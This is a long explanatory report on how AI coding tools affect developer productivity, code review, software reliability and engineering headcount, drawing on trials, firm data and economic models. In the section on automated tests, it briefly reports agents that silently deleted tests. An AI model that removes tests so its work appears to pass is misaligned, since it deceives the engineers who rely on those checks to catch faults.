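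In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) consider these figures unreliable and probably too low. By then, more developers were refusing to do half their work without AI, so those who expected the most from it stayed out of the study. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers in METR's study said they had left out some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. These were the tasks where AI would have helped most. One developer said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

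Leaving out even one task that AI greatly speeds up can hide most of the gain. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 2 hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. All ten take 38 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a saving of 47%. If the developer submits only the other nine tasks to a study, the measured saving is zero.

Developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Those who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR concluded that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much faster.

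A study can avoid these problems by giving everyone the same task and letting everyone use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a script for training a model. They were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

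Nobody in the pilot worked without AI, so it measures how much better the newer model was, not how much AI helped overall. If Opus 4.6 already saved people time on this task, the gain from Fable 5 over working without AI would be larger than 1.8 times. The pilot also covered only one task, and a computer can score the result by timing the script.

### Which engineers gain most

In the Microsoft autocomplete experiment, newer and more junior developers appeared to gain most. Developers who had been at the company for less than the median time (between two and four years) completed 39% more pull requests with Copilot, compared with 13% more for the rest. Juniors completed 40% more and seniors 7% more. But the estimates are noisy. If there were no true difference between the groups, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in five for length of service and one in eight for rank.

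The difference between newer and longer-serving developers is clearer when Cui and colleagues compare everyone Microsoft invited to use the tool with everyone it did not. Among newer developers, those invited made 15% more pull requests than those not invited, while among longer-serving developers they made 5% fewer. The difference between these two results is statistically significant. The comparison reflects both how many people used the tool and how much each user gained, and newer developers were more likely to adopt it and keep using it. A firm that offers autocomplete to everyone may therefore get most of the extra output from recent hires, even if the tool helps each user equally.

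At Google, senior engineers finished the task faster than juniors, but Paradis and colleagues found no reliable difference in how much AI helped the two groups. With 96 participants, they could have missed even a fairly large difference.

At Microsoft in 2026, the gain from command-line agents no longer fell steadily with experience. Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimated that, with three days' use a week, engineers with 5–15 years at the company merged about 21% more pull requests, while the newest and longest-serving staff gained more. Junior engineers and more senior managers also gained more than mid-level engineers.

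The gain was especially large for people in their first year, but they would have merged more code each month anyway as they learned the job. The researchers excluded anyone with less than six months at the company and still advise caution about the first-year result.

Percentages can also exaggerate the gains of people who write little code. A manager who goes from two pull requests a month to three gains 50%, while an engineer who goes from eight to ten gains 25% but adds twice as many pull requests. Even if juniors' gains are large and real, the firm may or may not hire more of them.

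### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Tools and date | People and work | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Copilot autocomplete, 2022–2023 | 4,867 developers at three firms, normal work | No Copilot | 26% more pull requests per user |
| Paradis and colleagues | Google's AI features, 2024 | 96 Google engineers, one set task | No AI | About 21% less time |
| Becker and colleagues, first trial | Mostly Cursor, early 2025 | 16 open-source developers, own projects | No AI | 19% more time |
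| Becker and colleagues, follow-up | Newer tools including agents, from August 2025 | 57 open-source developers, own projects | No AI | 18% less time (returning), 4% less (new) |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Command-line agents, early 2026 | Active Microsoft engineers, normal work | Older AI tools only | 24% more merged pull requests |
| METR, pilot | Fable 5, 2026 | One set research task | Opus 4.6 | Same result in 4.4 hours instead of 8 |

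Better tools explain only part of the spread, since developers who used Cursor in 2025 slowed down even though their tools were better than the autocomplete that sped up developers in 2022. The best evidence of improvement over time comes from METR's returning developers, who did the same kind of work in both trials. But only 10 of the 16 came back, and they chose which tasks to submit.

The setting probably matters as much. The open-source developers in METR's first trial knew their code so well that they had little to learn about it from an AI tool, and the tool's suggestions may not have met the standards they worked to. Google's engineers worked on unfamiliar code. In an even simpler laboratory test, people who built a very basic web server with Copilot finished 56% faster. Many of them were freelancers, and the AI's training data probably included many similar programs. An in-house engineer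 who has maintained a payment system for six years is more like METR's developers, while a new hire on the same team is more like Google's engineers.

Microsoft's 24% is the gain from adding agents to older AI tools, while the three-firm figure of 26% is the gain from giving autocomplete to engineers who had no AI tool. Multiplying the two (1.26 × 1.24 is about 1.56) doesn't show that engineers now produce 56% more than they did without AI, because the people and the methods were different. An engineer who lets an agent write the code also no longer gets much benefit from autocomplete.

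Chance could explain some of the remaining difference. The three-firm interval, 6% to 46%, contains all of Microsoft's 2026 interval. The interval for METR's returning developers runs from 38% less time to 9% more.

Finally, the choice of unit can change the measured gain even when the engineer and the tool stay the same, because engineers take on different work when some of it becomes easier. One Microsoft engineer used an agent to split a huge test project into five files, a kind of change the engineer would never have attempted before. In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR separates gains on the tasks people did before AI, gains on the tasks they do now, and gains in value.

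Suppose an engineer at an online retailer spends 30 hours a week coding and used to fix six bugs in that time, at five hours each. With an agent, each fix takes four hours. There are only six bugs to fix, so she spends the other six hours building three prototypes of new features, each of which would have taken ten hours by hand. She merges nine pull requests, one for each fix and each prototype.

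She is 1.25 times as fast on her old tasks, because 30 hours of repairs now take 24. She is twice as fast on her new mix of tasks, because the week's work would have taken 60 hours by hand. She produces 50% more pull requests. If each prototype is worth a tenth as much to the firm as a repair, the value of her work has risen by 5%.

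## Why extra code becomes much less extra software

A pull request does nothing for customers until the team has reviewed, tested and released it, and people still do much of that work. Suppose the online retailer's engineers write 40 pull requests a week and have time to review 50. A tool that doubles their output gives them 80 to review, but they can still merge only 50. A 100% increase in code written therefore produces only a 25% increase in code merged, and the backlog grows by 30 pull requests a week.

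Real teams are less rigid than this, because reviewers can hurry and a well-explained change takes less time to check. Demirer and colleagues built a model that allows for such cases and used it to study how much of an increase in code reaches released software.

### A model with six layers

The model has six layers, one for each step in the hierarchy from lines of code to releases. Output at the lowest layer is simply the effort that goes into writing code, whether the engineer or a tool supplies it. Each higher layer combines the output of the layer below with further effort, such as review:

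$$y_s=\left[\alpha_s\,y_{s-1}^{\rho_s}+(1-\alpha_s)\,e_s^{\rho_s}\right]^{1/\rho_s}$$

Here $y_s$ is output at layer $s$, $y_{s-1}$ is output at the layer below, $e_s$ is the effort at layer $s$, and $\alpha_s$ is the weight on the layer below. The exponent $\rho_s$ depends on how easily one input can stand in for the other. Effort can come from the engineer, the tool or both:

$$e_s=B_s\,h^{p}_s+\min(a_s,\ \phi_s\,h^{r}_s)$$

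The engineer spends $h^{p}_s$ hours doing the work herself and $h^{r}_s$ hours reviewing the tool's work, and $a_s$ is the amount the tool produces.

Demirer and colleagues define three ways a tool can help. It augments a layer if $B_s$ is above 1, so that each hour of the engineer's own work produces more. It partly automates a layer if it produces work that she has to review, which she does at a rate of $\phi_s$ per hour. If an agent writes 100 changes and she has four hours to review them at five an hour, the firm can use only 20 of them. A tool fully automates a layer if its work needs no review, in which case $\phi_s$ is infinite and the firm can use all 100 changes.

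| Tool | Lines of code | Files | Commits and pull requests | Projects and releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | Augments | No role | No role | No role |
| Supervised agent | Partly automates | Partly automates | Augments | No role |
| Autonomous agent | Partly or fully automates | Partly or fully automates | Partly or fully automates | No role |

A supervised agent augments work on commits and pull requests, for example by summarising a change for the reviewer, while an autonomous agent opens the pull request itself. A tool's effect on releases therefore depends on where in the hierarchy it helps, as well as how much. A gain in pull requests must pass through two more layers before it reaches releases, while a gain in lines of code must pass through five.

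### How much of a gain passes through

Suppose a tool multiplies output at one layer by $A$, while people put in the same effort as before at the layer above. Output at the upper layer then rises by the factor

$$G=\left[\theta A^{\rho}+(1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}.$$

The parameter $\theta$ measures how much the upper layer depends on the lower one. Starting from the original level, a 1% rise in the lower layer's output raises the upper layer's output by about $\theta$%. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily extra output from the lower layer can make up for a shortage of human effort. When $\sigma$ is below 1, $\rho$ is negative, and neither lower-layer output nor human effort is of much use without the other.

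Take $\sigma=0.25$, which makes $\rho=-3$, and an illustrative $\theta$ of 0.5. If output below rises 2.8-fold, output above rises by the factor

$$G=\left[0.5\times 2.8^{-3}+0.5\right]^{-1/3}\approx 1.24.$$

A 180% gain at the lower stage becomes a 24% gain at the stage above. Making the tool more powerful hardly helps, because $A^{-3}$ is already close to zero. Even if the rise at the lower stage were unlimited, $G$ would be $0.5^{-1/3}$, or about 1.26, so the gain at the stage above can never exceed 26%.

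The gain is much larger if extra code can more easily make up for scarce human effort. At $\sigma=1$ the formula becomes $G=A^{\theta}$, and the same 2.8-fold rise gives $2.8^{0.5}\approx1.67$, a gain of 67%. More code then always produces more software, with no ceiling.

The formula assumes that human effort at the upper layer stays fixed, but a firm can change it. If the retailer's tool also frees 20 hours of writing time a week, and each review takes an hour, the engineers can spend those hours on reviews and merge 70 pull requests instead of 50.

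### What happened on GitHub and in the app stores

Demirer and colleagues tested the model on public GitHub activity and Microsoft's confidential records of Copilot use. They identified Claude Code users by an instruction file that the tool reads, and Codex users by a label in their branch names.

The study matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier. Comparing adopters with apparent non-users in the same year would have been misleading, since many developers use AI without leaving a public trace. People also tend to try a new tool when they are busy, so the comparison developer had to have opened a pull request on the matching date. Because adopters were unusually active in the first few weeks after adoption, the main results cover weeks 21–30.

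| Gain after adoption | Lines of code | Files | Commits | Pull requests | Projects | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228% | 51% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Supervised agents | 741% | 187% | 109% | 65% | 26% | 20% |
| Autonomous agents | 658% | 52% | 34% | 72% | 14% | Cannot release |
| Sum, rounded | 1,630% | 290% | 180% | 150% | 50% | 30% |

Developers made about 180% more commits, worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. A "project" here is a separate code repository that the developer contributed to, whether or not it is a finished product.

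The totals add the gains of developers who adopted autocomplete in 2022 to those of different developers who adopted agents in 2025. They also average individual percentages, so a developer who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as one who goes from 20 to 40. With supervised agents, the least active quarter of developers made 217% more commits, while the most active quarter, who averaged about 21 a week, made 62% more. Full-time in-house engineers are probably more like the most active group.

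Some of the gain may also come from busy periods that the matching missed. Developers who adopted Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, made 23% more commits, though Docker itself may have helped them. The gain in releases was 29% for Claude Code users and close to zero for users of Codex and GitHub's supervised agent.

The researchers estimated $\theta$ and $\sigma$ from the autocomplete results alone, because autocomplete affects only the lowest layer and its gain has to pass through all the others. The best fit was $\theta\approx0.75$ and $\sigma\approx0.25$. Applying the formula five times with these values gives gains of 54%, 30%, 19%, 13% and 9% from files up to releases, close to the measured 51%, 36%, 11%, 14% and 10%. But the researchers fitted two parameters to only five measurements, and assumed that both parameters are the same at every layer. They treat the result as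 suggestive evidence that code and human effort are strong complements, meaning that more of one adds little without more of the other.

With the same two values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9.5%, barely more than the fitted gain from autocomplete. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, so if the model is right, they must also help with work beyond writing code.

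The researchers then looked at whether more software was reaching users. New iPhone and iPad apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome browser extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in mid-2026, and new Android apps recovered from 42,000 to about 60,000 a month after years of decline. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, had no such increase.

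Yet total use of the new apps didn't rise. The total ratings and downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months were flat or falling. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra apps are poor or users didn't find them among so many others.

These results are an imperfect guide to firms with their own engineers. The GitHub data come mostly from public code, and the app stores leave out software that a firm sells to other businesses or writes for its own use. The researchers could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads. An established firm may also use its extra code to improve an existing product, and that improvement would not appear as a new app.

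### What happened inside 718 firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studies the kind of software that public data don't cover, using records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The data cover about 700,000 workers at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, and link code to issues, calendars, personnel records and AI tool use.

Firms adopted the tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes at a firm that had just adopted them with changes at firms that had not, over the same months. Suppose a firm's monthly pull requests rise from 100 to 130 after it adopts the tools, while those at similar firms without them rise from 100 to 107. The estimated effect is 23 more pull requests a month, or 23%.

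This comparison is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Chen and Stratton argue that much of the timing of adoption depends on how long security checks, legal approval and pilots take, which has little to do with how fast a firm is growing. That is plausible, but a firm that speeds up legal approval may also be speeding up other changes.

Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. The gains from autocomplete and chat assistants were 12%, 9% and 5%, and only the gain in commits was statistically significant. These figures average over everyone at a firm that adopted the tools, including engineers who never opened them, which may partly explain why they are smaller than the GitHub estimates.

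Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting completed issues, which teams close once the code is live, and completed epics, which are whole features or projects made up of many issues. Both counts rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but the increases could have been due to chance. Based on the estimates, any gain was probably no more than 12%.

The GitHub model predicts a similar result. With its fitted values, 23% more pull requests gives about 15% more output one layer up and 11% two layers up. Chen and Stratton's result is therefore evidence that much of the gain is lost along the way, but not that all of it is.

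The researchers trace much of the loss to code review. With agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and engineers had to revise a larger share of changes. Jellyfish, writing about an earlier version of the study, suggested that firms may also have used the tools for low-risk chores, or that teams may have been waiting for requirements and design decisions, which faster coding doesn't speed up. It may also be too early to see the full effect, since a large feature can take months to finish.

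### How one firm's reviewers coped

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines in more detail how reviewers cope with the extra code, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized business-software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company reached it in the tenth month. The researchers estimate that AI raised pull requests per developer by a factor of between 1.5 and 2.09. The range is wide because part of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time, whether or not they used the tools.

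Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold from early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The number of pull requests with no human review rose about ninefold.

AI reviewers handled much of the extra review work, with the share of pull requests they checked rising from about 19% to 84%. After adjusting for size, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written still took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than others by the same author in the same month. They drew about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision, which suggests that reviewers needed longer to understand the code, not that it was worse.

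The share of changes that the team later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This suggests that quality did not collapse, but both measures miss faults nobody has noticed, system failures, and code that will be hard to change in two years. He and his colleagues also warn that the company's unlimited AI budget and many new repositories make it an unusually favourable case. In repositories from before 2022, the gain in pull requests was 12% and not statistically significant, compared with 44% in newer ones.

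### Faster delivery and more failures

A team can also get more code through review but then have to fix the problems it causes after release. DORA, a research group at Google Cloud, surveys software teams about speed and reliability. Its term "throughput" covers how quickly and how often a team puts changes into use, including how fast it recovers from a failed one. "Instability" covers the share of deployments (putting new code into use) that need immediate repair and the share made only because something broke.

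In DORA's 2024 survey, respondents who used AI more reported lower throughput and more instability. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) reports on the next survey, of nearly 5,000 people in June and July 2025. This time, greater AI use was associated with higher throughput, but still with more instability. The analyst firm RedMonk (2025) notes that AI use had also increased over the year. Teams may have learned to deliver AI-written code faster before they learned to catch its faults. But the answers are self-reported, and teams that use a lot of AI may differ in other ways, such as working on newer, less settled products.

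A small rise in the failure rate adds more failures when a team deploys more often. According to *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), the share of failed deployments rises from 5% to 6% in a DORA model of the financial return on AI. If a team also doubled its deployments from 100 to 200 a month, its failures would rise from 5 to 12 a month, and engineers would have to leave other work to repair them.

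Hyrax's *The Review Gap Is Now Measurable* (2026) cites more alarming figures from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering work. In data on 22,000 developers, incidents per pull request rose 243%, and merges without any review rose 31%. The rise in incidents could partly reflect a low starting point or better recording, so it is weak evidence of how much less reliable the software became. Hyrax is also a software vendor with an interest in the problem.

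Some of the extra code never reaches a release. CircleCI, which runs automated builds and tests for other companies, examined 28.7 million test runs. According to Hyrax (2026), the median team's activity grew 15% on the branches where engineers develop changes but fell 7% on the main branch. Only about 71% of runs on the main branch succeeded. Average activity across all teams grew 59%, so activity must have grown far more at a minority of teams than at the typical one.

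### What firms do about the bottleneck

The simplest remedy is to keep changes small. A reviewer can hold forty lines in her head, and if they cause trouble the team can undo them without losing much else. Summarizing DORA's 2025 findings in *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there*, Sev (2026) reports that teams working in small batches had less friction and better product performance.

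Pull requests have been getting larger. The average in DX's 2026 data grew from 42 to 72 lines. At the company He and colleagues studied, the median grew from 35 to 61 lines while the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, so the amount of code per reviewer may have more than tripled. Splitting a change into smaller ones makes each review easier but doesn't reduce the total amount of code that someone has to understand.

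Automated tests can reduce the work of checking extra code, because a computer can check a thousand changes as easily as ten. In a pilot at Adidas, which has nearly a thousand developers, teams with fast feedback and loosely connected systems gained 20–30% in commits, pull requests and feature delivery speed. Teams whose work was tied to the company's central business software, where feedback was slow, gained little or nothing. These are the company's own figures, given in the foreword to DORA's report. The teams with fast feedback may also have been better in other ways.

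Tests help only if they are good. The same foreword mentions agents that silently deleted tests. In DevOps Paradox's *DOP 365* (2026), the engineer Viktor Farcic warns that an agent copies what it finds, so a codebase full of unreliable tests soon has more of them. A person therefore still has to check what the tests cover, especially when an agent wrote both the test and the code.

After Spotify's monthly merged changes more than doubled, the company reviewed its quality controls and changed how it tests code, monitors running systems and reverses bad releases, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Quick reversal limits the harm from a missed fault, so a firm can read less of the low-risk code. It helps less when a fault does lasting damage before anyone notices, such as charging customers twice.

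A growing number of firms also use AI to review code. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* reports that GitHub's Copilot has carried out more than 60 million reviews and that an agent takes part in over a fifth of reviews on GitHub. Automated review helped the company in He and colleagues' study keep merging changes at three times the volume, with no rise in the share that were reversed. This is the most direct evidence that AI review can relieve the bottleneck, though it comes from one company that changed many things at once.

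It is less clear how much AI reviewers catch. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a study of what practitioners write about reviewing, cites research in which agents reviewing other agents' work focused more on style than on deeper problems. People may also review a change less carefully once an AI has approved it. An agent that checks naming and formatting can still help if people use the time it saves to check whether the change does the right thing.

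Some firms change the whole process instead of speeding up one step. One option is to decide in advance which changes need human review. A correction to a help page might go through on tests alone, while a change to payments would always need an experienced reviewer. Late in the period He and colleagues studied, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, which shortened the wait for many of them.

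A team at Google Cloud found that developers who faced constant small approval requests began to click "Approve" by reflex. The team set fixed boundaries for the agents, stopped approval requests in the evenings and at weekends, and held weekly sessions to share what people had learned. It offers no measurements of the effect, but reflexive approval is a danger wherever a click counts as a review.

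The gains also depend on how a firm arranges its code. Platform Engineering (2026), reporting on 20 million pull requests from 1,000 companies, found large gains where a firm keeps its code in one place and little gain where the code is highly scattered. This is compatible with Adidas's success with loosely connected systems, because a firm can keep all its code together and still let each team test and release its part separately. An agent can then see how the parts fit together, and teams don't have to wait for each other.

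Such changes take months and use up engineers' time. None of this evidence comes from a randomised trial, so the firms that redesign their work well may be the ones that would have gained most anyway.

### Whether the counts miss larger or better work

A sceptic could reply that all these counts treat small and large pieces of work alike. If the retailer releases software every second Tuesday, it will have about 26 releases a year however much code its engineers write. The extra work would then make each release larger, which the GitHub study would not measure.

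Demirer and colleagues answer a different version of this objection. Agents write long-winded code, which inflates lines and files, but the pattern also appears with autocomplete, where the developer accepts each suggestion. If AI led developers to split their work into more pull requests, that would overstate the gains at the higher layers. Neither point rules out releases containing more than before, so the 30% figure could understate the gain in finished software.

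Chen and Stratton's count of issues doesn't depend on a release schedule, but the issues could also have become larger. The increase would not have to be large to matter. If firms completed 12% more issues, the most the estimates allow, and each was 10% larger, total work would be up by 23% (1.12 × 1.10), the same as the gain in pull requests. If the number of issues had not changed, each would have to be 23% larger to match that gain.

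To check this, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would take to resolve each issue. The average predicted time did not change after firms adopted AI, which makes it less likely that larger issues explain the missing output. But the prediction doesn't measure how well the engineer did the job. Two repairs to the delivery-date page might have the same predicted time even if one lasts for years and the other breaks at Christmas.

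Jellyfish suggests that some of the saved time went into more testing, more careful reviews and repairing old code. Customers may benefit from this work later, but counts of issues or features would not include it. If this were the main use of the saved time, software should become more reliable, yet DORA found more instability where people used more AI. At the company studied by He and colleagues, the share of reversed changes fell slightly, so better quality may explain part of the gap in some firms.

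Some of the best evidence that the extra work was substantial comes from the same company. By April 2026, pull requests per developer were up 1.8-fold at the observed level of AI use. Pull requests for new features were up 2.1-fold and those for bug fixes 2.6-fold, so developers were not just adding routine maintenance or splitting up old work. But the researchers sorted pull requests partly by their titles, which AI tools often write, and could not tell how many of the fixes repaired faults in new AI-written code.

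Faros AI's figures conflict more directly with Chen and Stratton's. In 2025, Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* described 98% more merged pull requests and 21% more completed tasks, with no change in how fast organisations delivered software. In the 2026 data that Hyrax cites, completed epics per developer were up 66%. The gains may have begun to reach finished features by then, but epics per developer can also rise because teams define smaller epics or because the firm employs fewer developers to finish the same number.

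Chen and Stratton's comparison with firms that had not yet adopted the tools is the stronger test because it removes trends that affect every firm. But its data end in March 2026, so it cannot show whether more of the gain has reached finished work since then.

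## How output per engineer relates to the number of engineers

The number of engineers a firm needs, $N$, is the amount of software it wants, $Q$, divided by the amount each engineer can finish, $P$:

$$N=\frac{Q}{P}$$

AI coding tools raise output per engineer, $P$, and by making software cheaper they may also raise total output, $Q$. The number of engineers rises if $Q$ grows by a larger percentage than $P$, and falls if $Q$ grows by a smaller percentage.

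### A formula for headcount

Suppose the tools multiply each engineer's output by $A$. If engineers are the firm's only cost and their pay doesn't change, the cost of a given piece of software falls to $1/A$ of what it was. How the firm responds depends on its demand elasticity, $\varepsilon$, which is the percentage by which the amount of software it wants rises when the cost falls by 1%. If $\varepsilon$ is the same all the way down, the firm wants $A^{\varepsilon}$ times as much software, and

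$$\frac{N_{\text{after}}}{N_{\text{before}}}=\frac{A^{\varepsilon}}{A}=A^{\varepsilon-1}.$$

For a firm with 100 engineers and an $A$ of 1.24, the size of the gain in merged pull requests at Microsoft, the results are:

| Demand elasticity | Software wanted (100 before) | Engineers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed amount of software) | 100 | 81 |
| 0.5 | 111 | 90 |
| 1 | 124 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 138 | 111 |

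The same tool therefore costs one firm 19 posts and adds 11 at another.

The formula is based on finished software, which merged pull requests only approximate. If review and testing hold up most of the extra code and each engineer finishes only 5% more, the firm needs 95 engineers at an elasticity of 0 and 102 at 1.5. A review bottleneck therefore reduces job losses when elasticity is low and limits job growth when it is high.

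Pay may change too. If engineers who produce 24% more also get a 10% raise, software becomes 11% cheaper instead of 19%. At an elasticity of 1.5, the firm then needs 97 engineers instead of 111.

### When engineers are only part of the cost

Software also requires product managers, designers, testers and computing power. Let engineers account for a share $s$ of the total cost, and assume that each piece of software needs the same amount of everything else as before. If each engineer finishes 1% more, the total cost falls by only $s$%, and the firm wants $s\varepsilon$% more software. The percentage change in headcount is then about

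$$s\varepsilon-1,$$

which is zero when $\varepsilon=1/s$. If engineers are 60% of the cost, the elasticity has to be 1.67, not 1, for the firm to keep all of them.

That rule is exact only for small gains. With an $A$ of 1.24, the cost falls to $0.4+0.6/1.24$, or 88% of what it was, and the break-even elasticity is 1.74. At an elasticity of 1.5, the firm needs 97 engineers, three fewer than it has. If engineers were its only cost, it would hire 11 more.

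*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) gives a more general version of this accounting. It splits the change in a firm's demand for any group of technical staff into three parts: how much more software the firm makes, how much less labour each task takes, and which tasks move to or from other people. The formulas above leave out the last part. If product managers start making small code changes themselves, as at Superhuman, the firm may need fewer engineers even if its demand for software has not changed.

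### What makes a firm want more software

Managers usually decide project by project, so a firm's demand elasticity depends on how much its possible projects are worth. Suppose the online retailer employs 100 engineers at $200,000 each and builds 20 projects a year, each taking five engineers and costing $1 million. It builds every project worth at least $1 million. With an $A$ of 1.24, a project takes about four engineers and costs about $806,000.

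If five more projects on the list are worth between $806,000 and $1 million, the retailer builds 25 and needs 101 engineers. With only one such project it needs 85, and with ten it needs 121. A long backlog therefore doesn't guarantee hiring. Five hundred ideas worth $100,000 each would add no jobs, because each would still cost $806,000 to build. They would be worth building only if working with the tools became about ten times as productive as working by hand.

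Some of the new demand may come from software the firm already has. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) argues that agents can make it cheaper to adapt a program as circumstances change, so firms may keep altering software they used to leave alone.

Demand for software also depends on whether software is the firm's product or a cost of selling something else. A company that sells accounting software can attract customers with new features and serve thousands of them with the same code. For the retailer, which sells shoes, software is a cost. If it makes up 5% of total costs, a 19% fall in the cost of software lowers the total by about 1%, which will hardly increase shoe sales. The retailer also doesn't need a second payroll system just because payroll systems have become cheaper. Its demand for better product search could be much more elastic, since better search might increase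 sales directly. A firm can therefore have too many engineers on one team and too few on another.

The elasticity is usually higher for one firm acting alone than for its industry. If only one retailer has good tools, it can build features that win customers from its competitors, so extra software is worth a lot to it. Once every retailer has the same tools, the features partly cancel out, and only growth in the whole market brings in more money. But a firm may also have to match its rivals' features just to keep its customers, which can stop the number of engineers from falling even if nobody's sales grow.

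Some firms decide what to spend on engineering before they decide what to build. If the retailer has a fixed budget of $20 million for engineers' pay, it employs 100 of them however productive the tools make them, and gets 24% more software. A demand elasticity of exactly 1 gives the same result. The result no longer holds if the firm cuts the budget because last year's software would now cost only $16 million.

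AI can also reduce a firm's demand for engineers without changing how they work. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* gives the examples of Chegg, which sells homework help, and Stack Overflow, both of which laid off staff after AI reduced demand for their products.

### How elastic the demand for software is

The best available figures are growth rates, which give only a rough idea of the elasticity. *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026) divides US software output, adjusted for price changes, by the number of software developers. Output per developer grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. Total software output grew faster, at about 9.3% a year, so the country needed more developers.

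From 2003 to 2025, output per developer rose by 150%, or a little over 4% a year. Dividing the 9.3% annual growth in demand by that gives an elasticity of about 2. But this assumes demand grew only because software became cheaper, and in those years people also bought smartphones and moved their shopping and banking online. If demand would have grown by 5% a year anyway, the remaining 4.3% implies an elasticity of about 1, at which the number of engineers stays the same if they are the only cost. The record is good evidence that demand for software can grow faster than productivity for decades, but much weaker evidence about what happens when only the cost changes.

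Bessen argues that since developers' output more than doubled while their numbers grew, a further 50% gain should also create jobs. He adds that demand can reach a limit. In the 19th century machines eliminated most of the labour needed to make cloth, yet textile employment grew for over a century because people bought much more cloth. By the middle of the 20th century people had plenty of clothes, and lower prices no longer increased sales much. Demand for software has no obvious limit of this kind, though people have limited time to use it. The new phone apps that Demirer and colleagues counted did not increase total app use.

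High demand also helps engineers only if people do the extra work. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which firms can fill positions with people or AI workers. With a demand elasticity of 1.5, the formula above would have predicted more jobs, but unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points because AI workers could take the new positions as well as the old ones. With elasticities of 4 and 8, unemployment rose by only 0.7 and 0.3 points, because firms grew enough to employ both people and AI workers. In each case AI did about a third of the work.

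These results come from a model whose workers are not software engineers, so the exact thresholds mean little here. They still show why demand elasticity alone doesn't determine whether employment grows. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about the Jevons paradox, the observation that people may use more of a resource when it is used more efficiently. An occupation grows if demand for its work is elastic and technology is a poor substitute for its workers. If agents can do the whole job, a firm may want twice as much software without hiring any more engineers.

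### When tools take over tasks and create new ones

The headcount formula treats a tool as something that makes each engineer faster. An agent that fixes a fault by itself does something different, because the engineer no longer performs that task at all. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, built a theory around this difference. They start from the identity

$$\text{wage bill}=\text{value added}\times\text{labour share}.$$

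Value added is a firm's sales minus what it pays suppliers, and the labour share is the fraction of value added that goes to workers.

Automation has two opposing effects on the wage bill. The displacement effect lowers the labour share because machines take over work that people did. The productivity effect increases the labour needed for the remaining tasks because automation lowers costs and the firm produces more.

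A hypothetical software company has value added of $40 million and pays half of it to its 100 engineers. Agents take over some of their tasks, and the engineers' share falls to 45%. The company can still afford all 100 at the same pay if value added rises by 11%, to $44.4 million. If it rises by only 5%, their wage bill falls to $18.9 million, enough for 94 engineers.

An automation technology that barely saves money can therefore be worse for workers than one that saves a lot. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the first kind "so-so technologies" and give automated customer service as an example. Suppose an agent takes over work that five engineers did for $1 million a year. If it costs $950,000, including the time people spend checking it, the firm loses five engineering posts and has $50,000 to spend on something else. If it costs $100,000, the firm loses the same five posts but saves $900,000,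 enough to employ four engineers on other projects. Whether it does so depends again on whether it has projects worth that much.

Technology can also create tasks that people do better than machines, which raises the labour share. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect. For engineers, new tasks include writing precise specifications for agents, deciding what an agent may access, and building tests that catch its mistakes. About half of US employment growth from 1980 to 2015 came in occupations where job titles or tasks had changed.

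The new work may be in a different firm or industry. Between 1850 and 1870, as American farmers adopted horse-powered reapers and harvesters, the labour share in farming fell from 33% to 17%. Demand for labour still grew across the economy, but largely because industry expanded, which did little to help workers who wanted to stay in farming. New tasks also don't always arrive fast enough. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute slower US employment growth in the three decades before their study to faster displacement, fewer new tasks and weak productivity growth.

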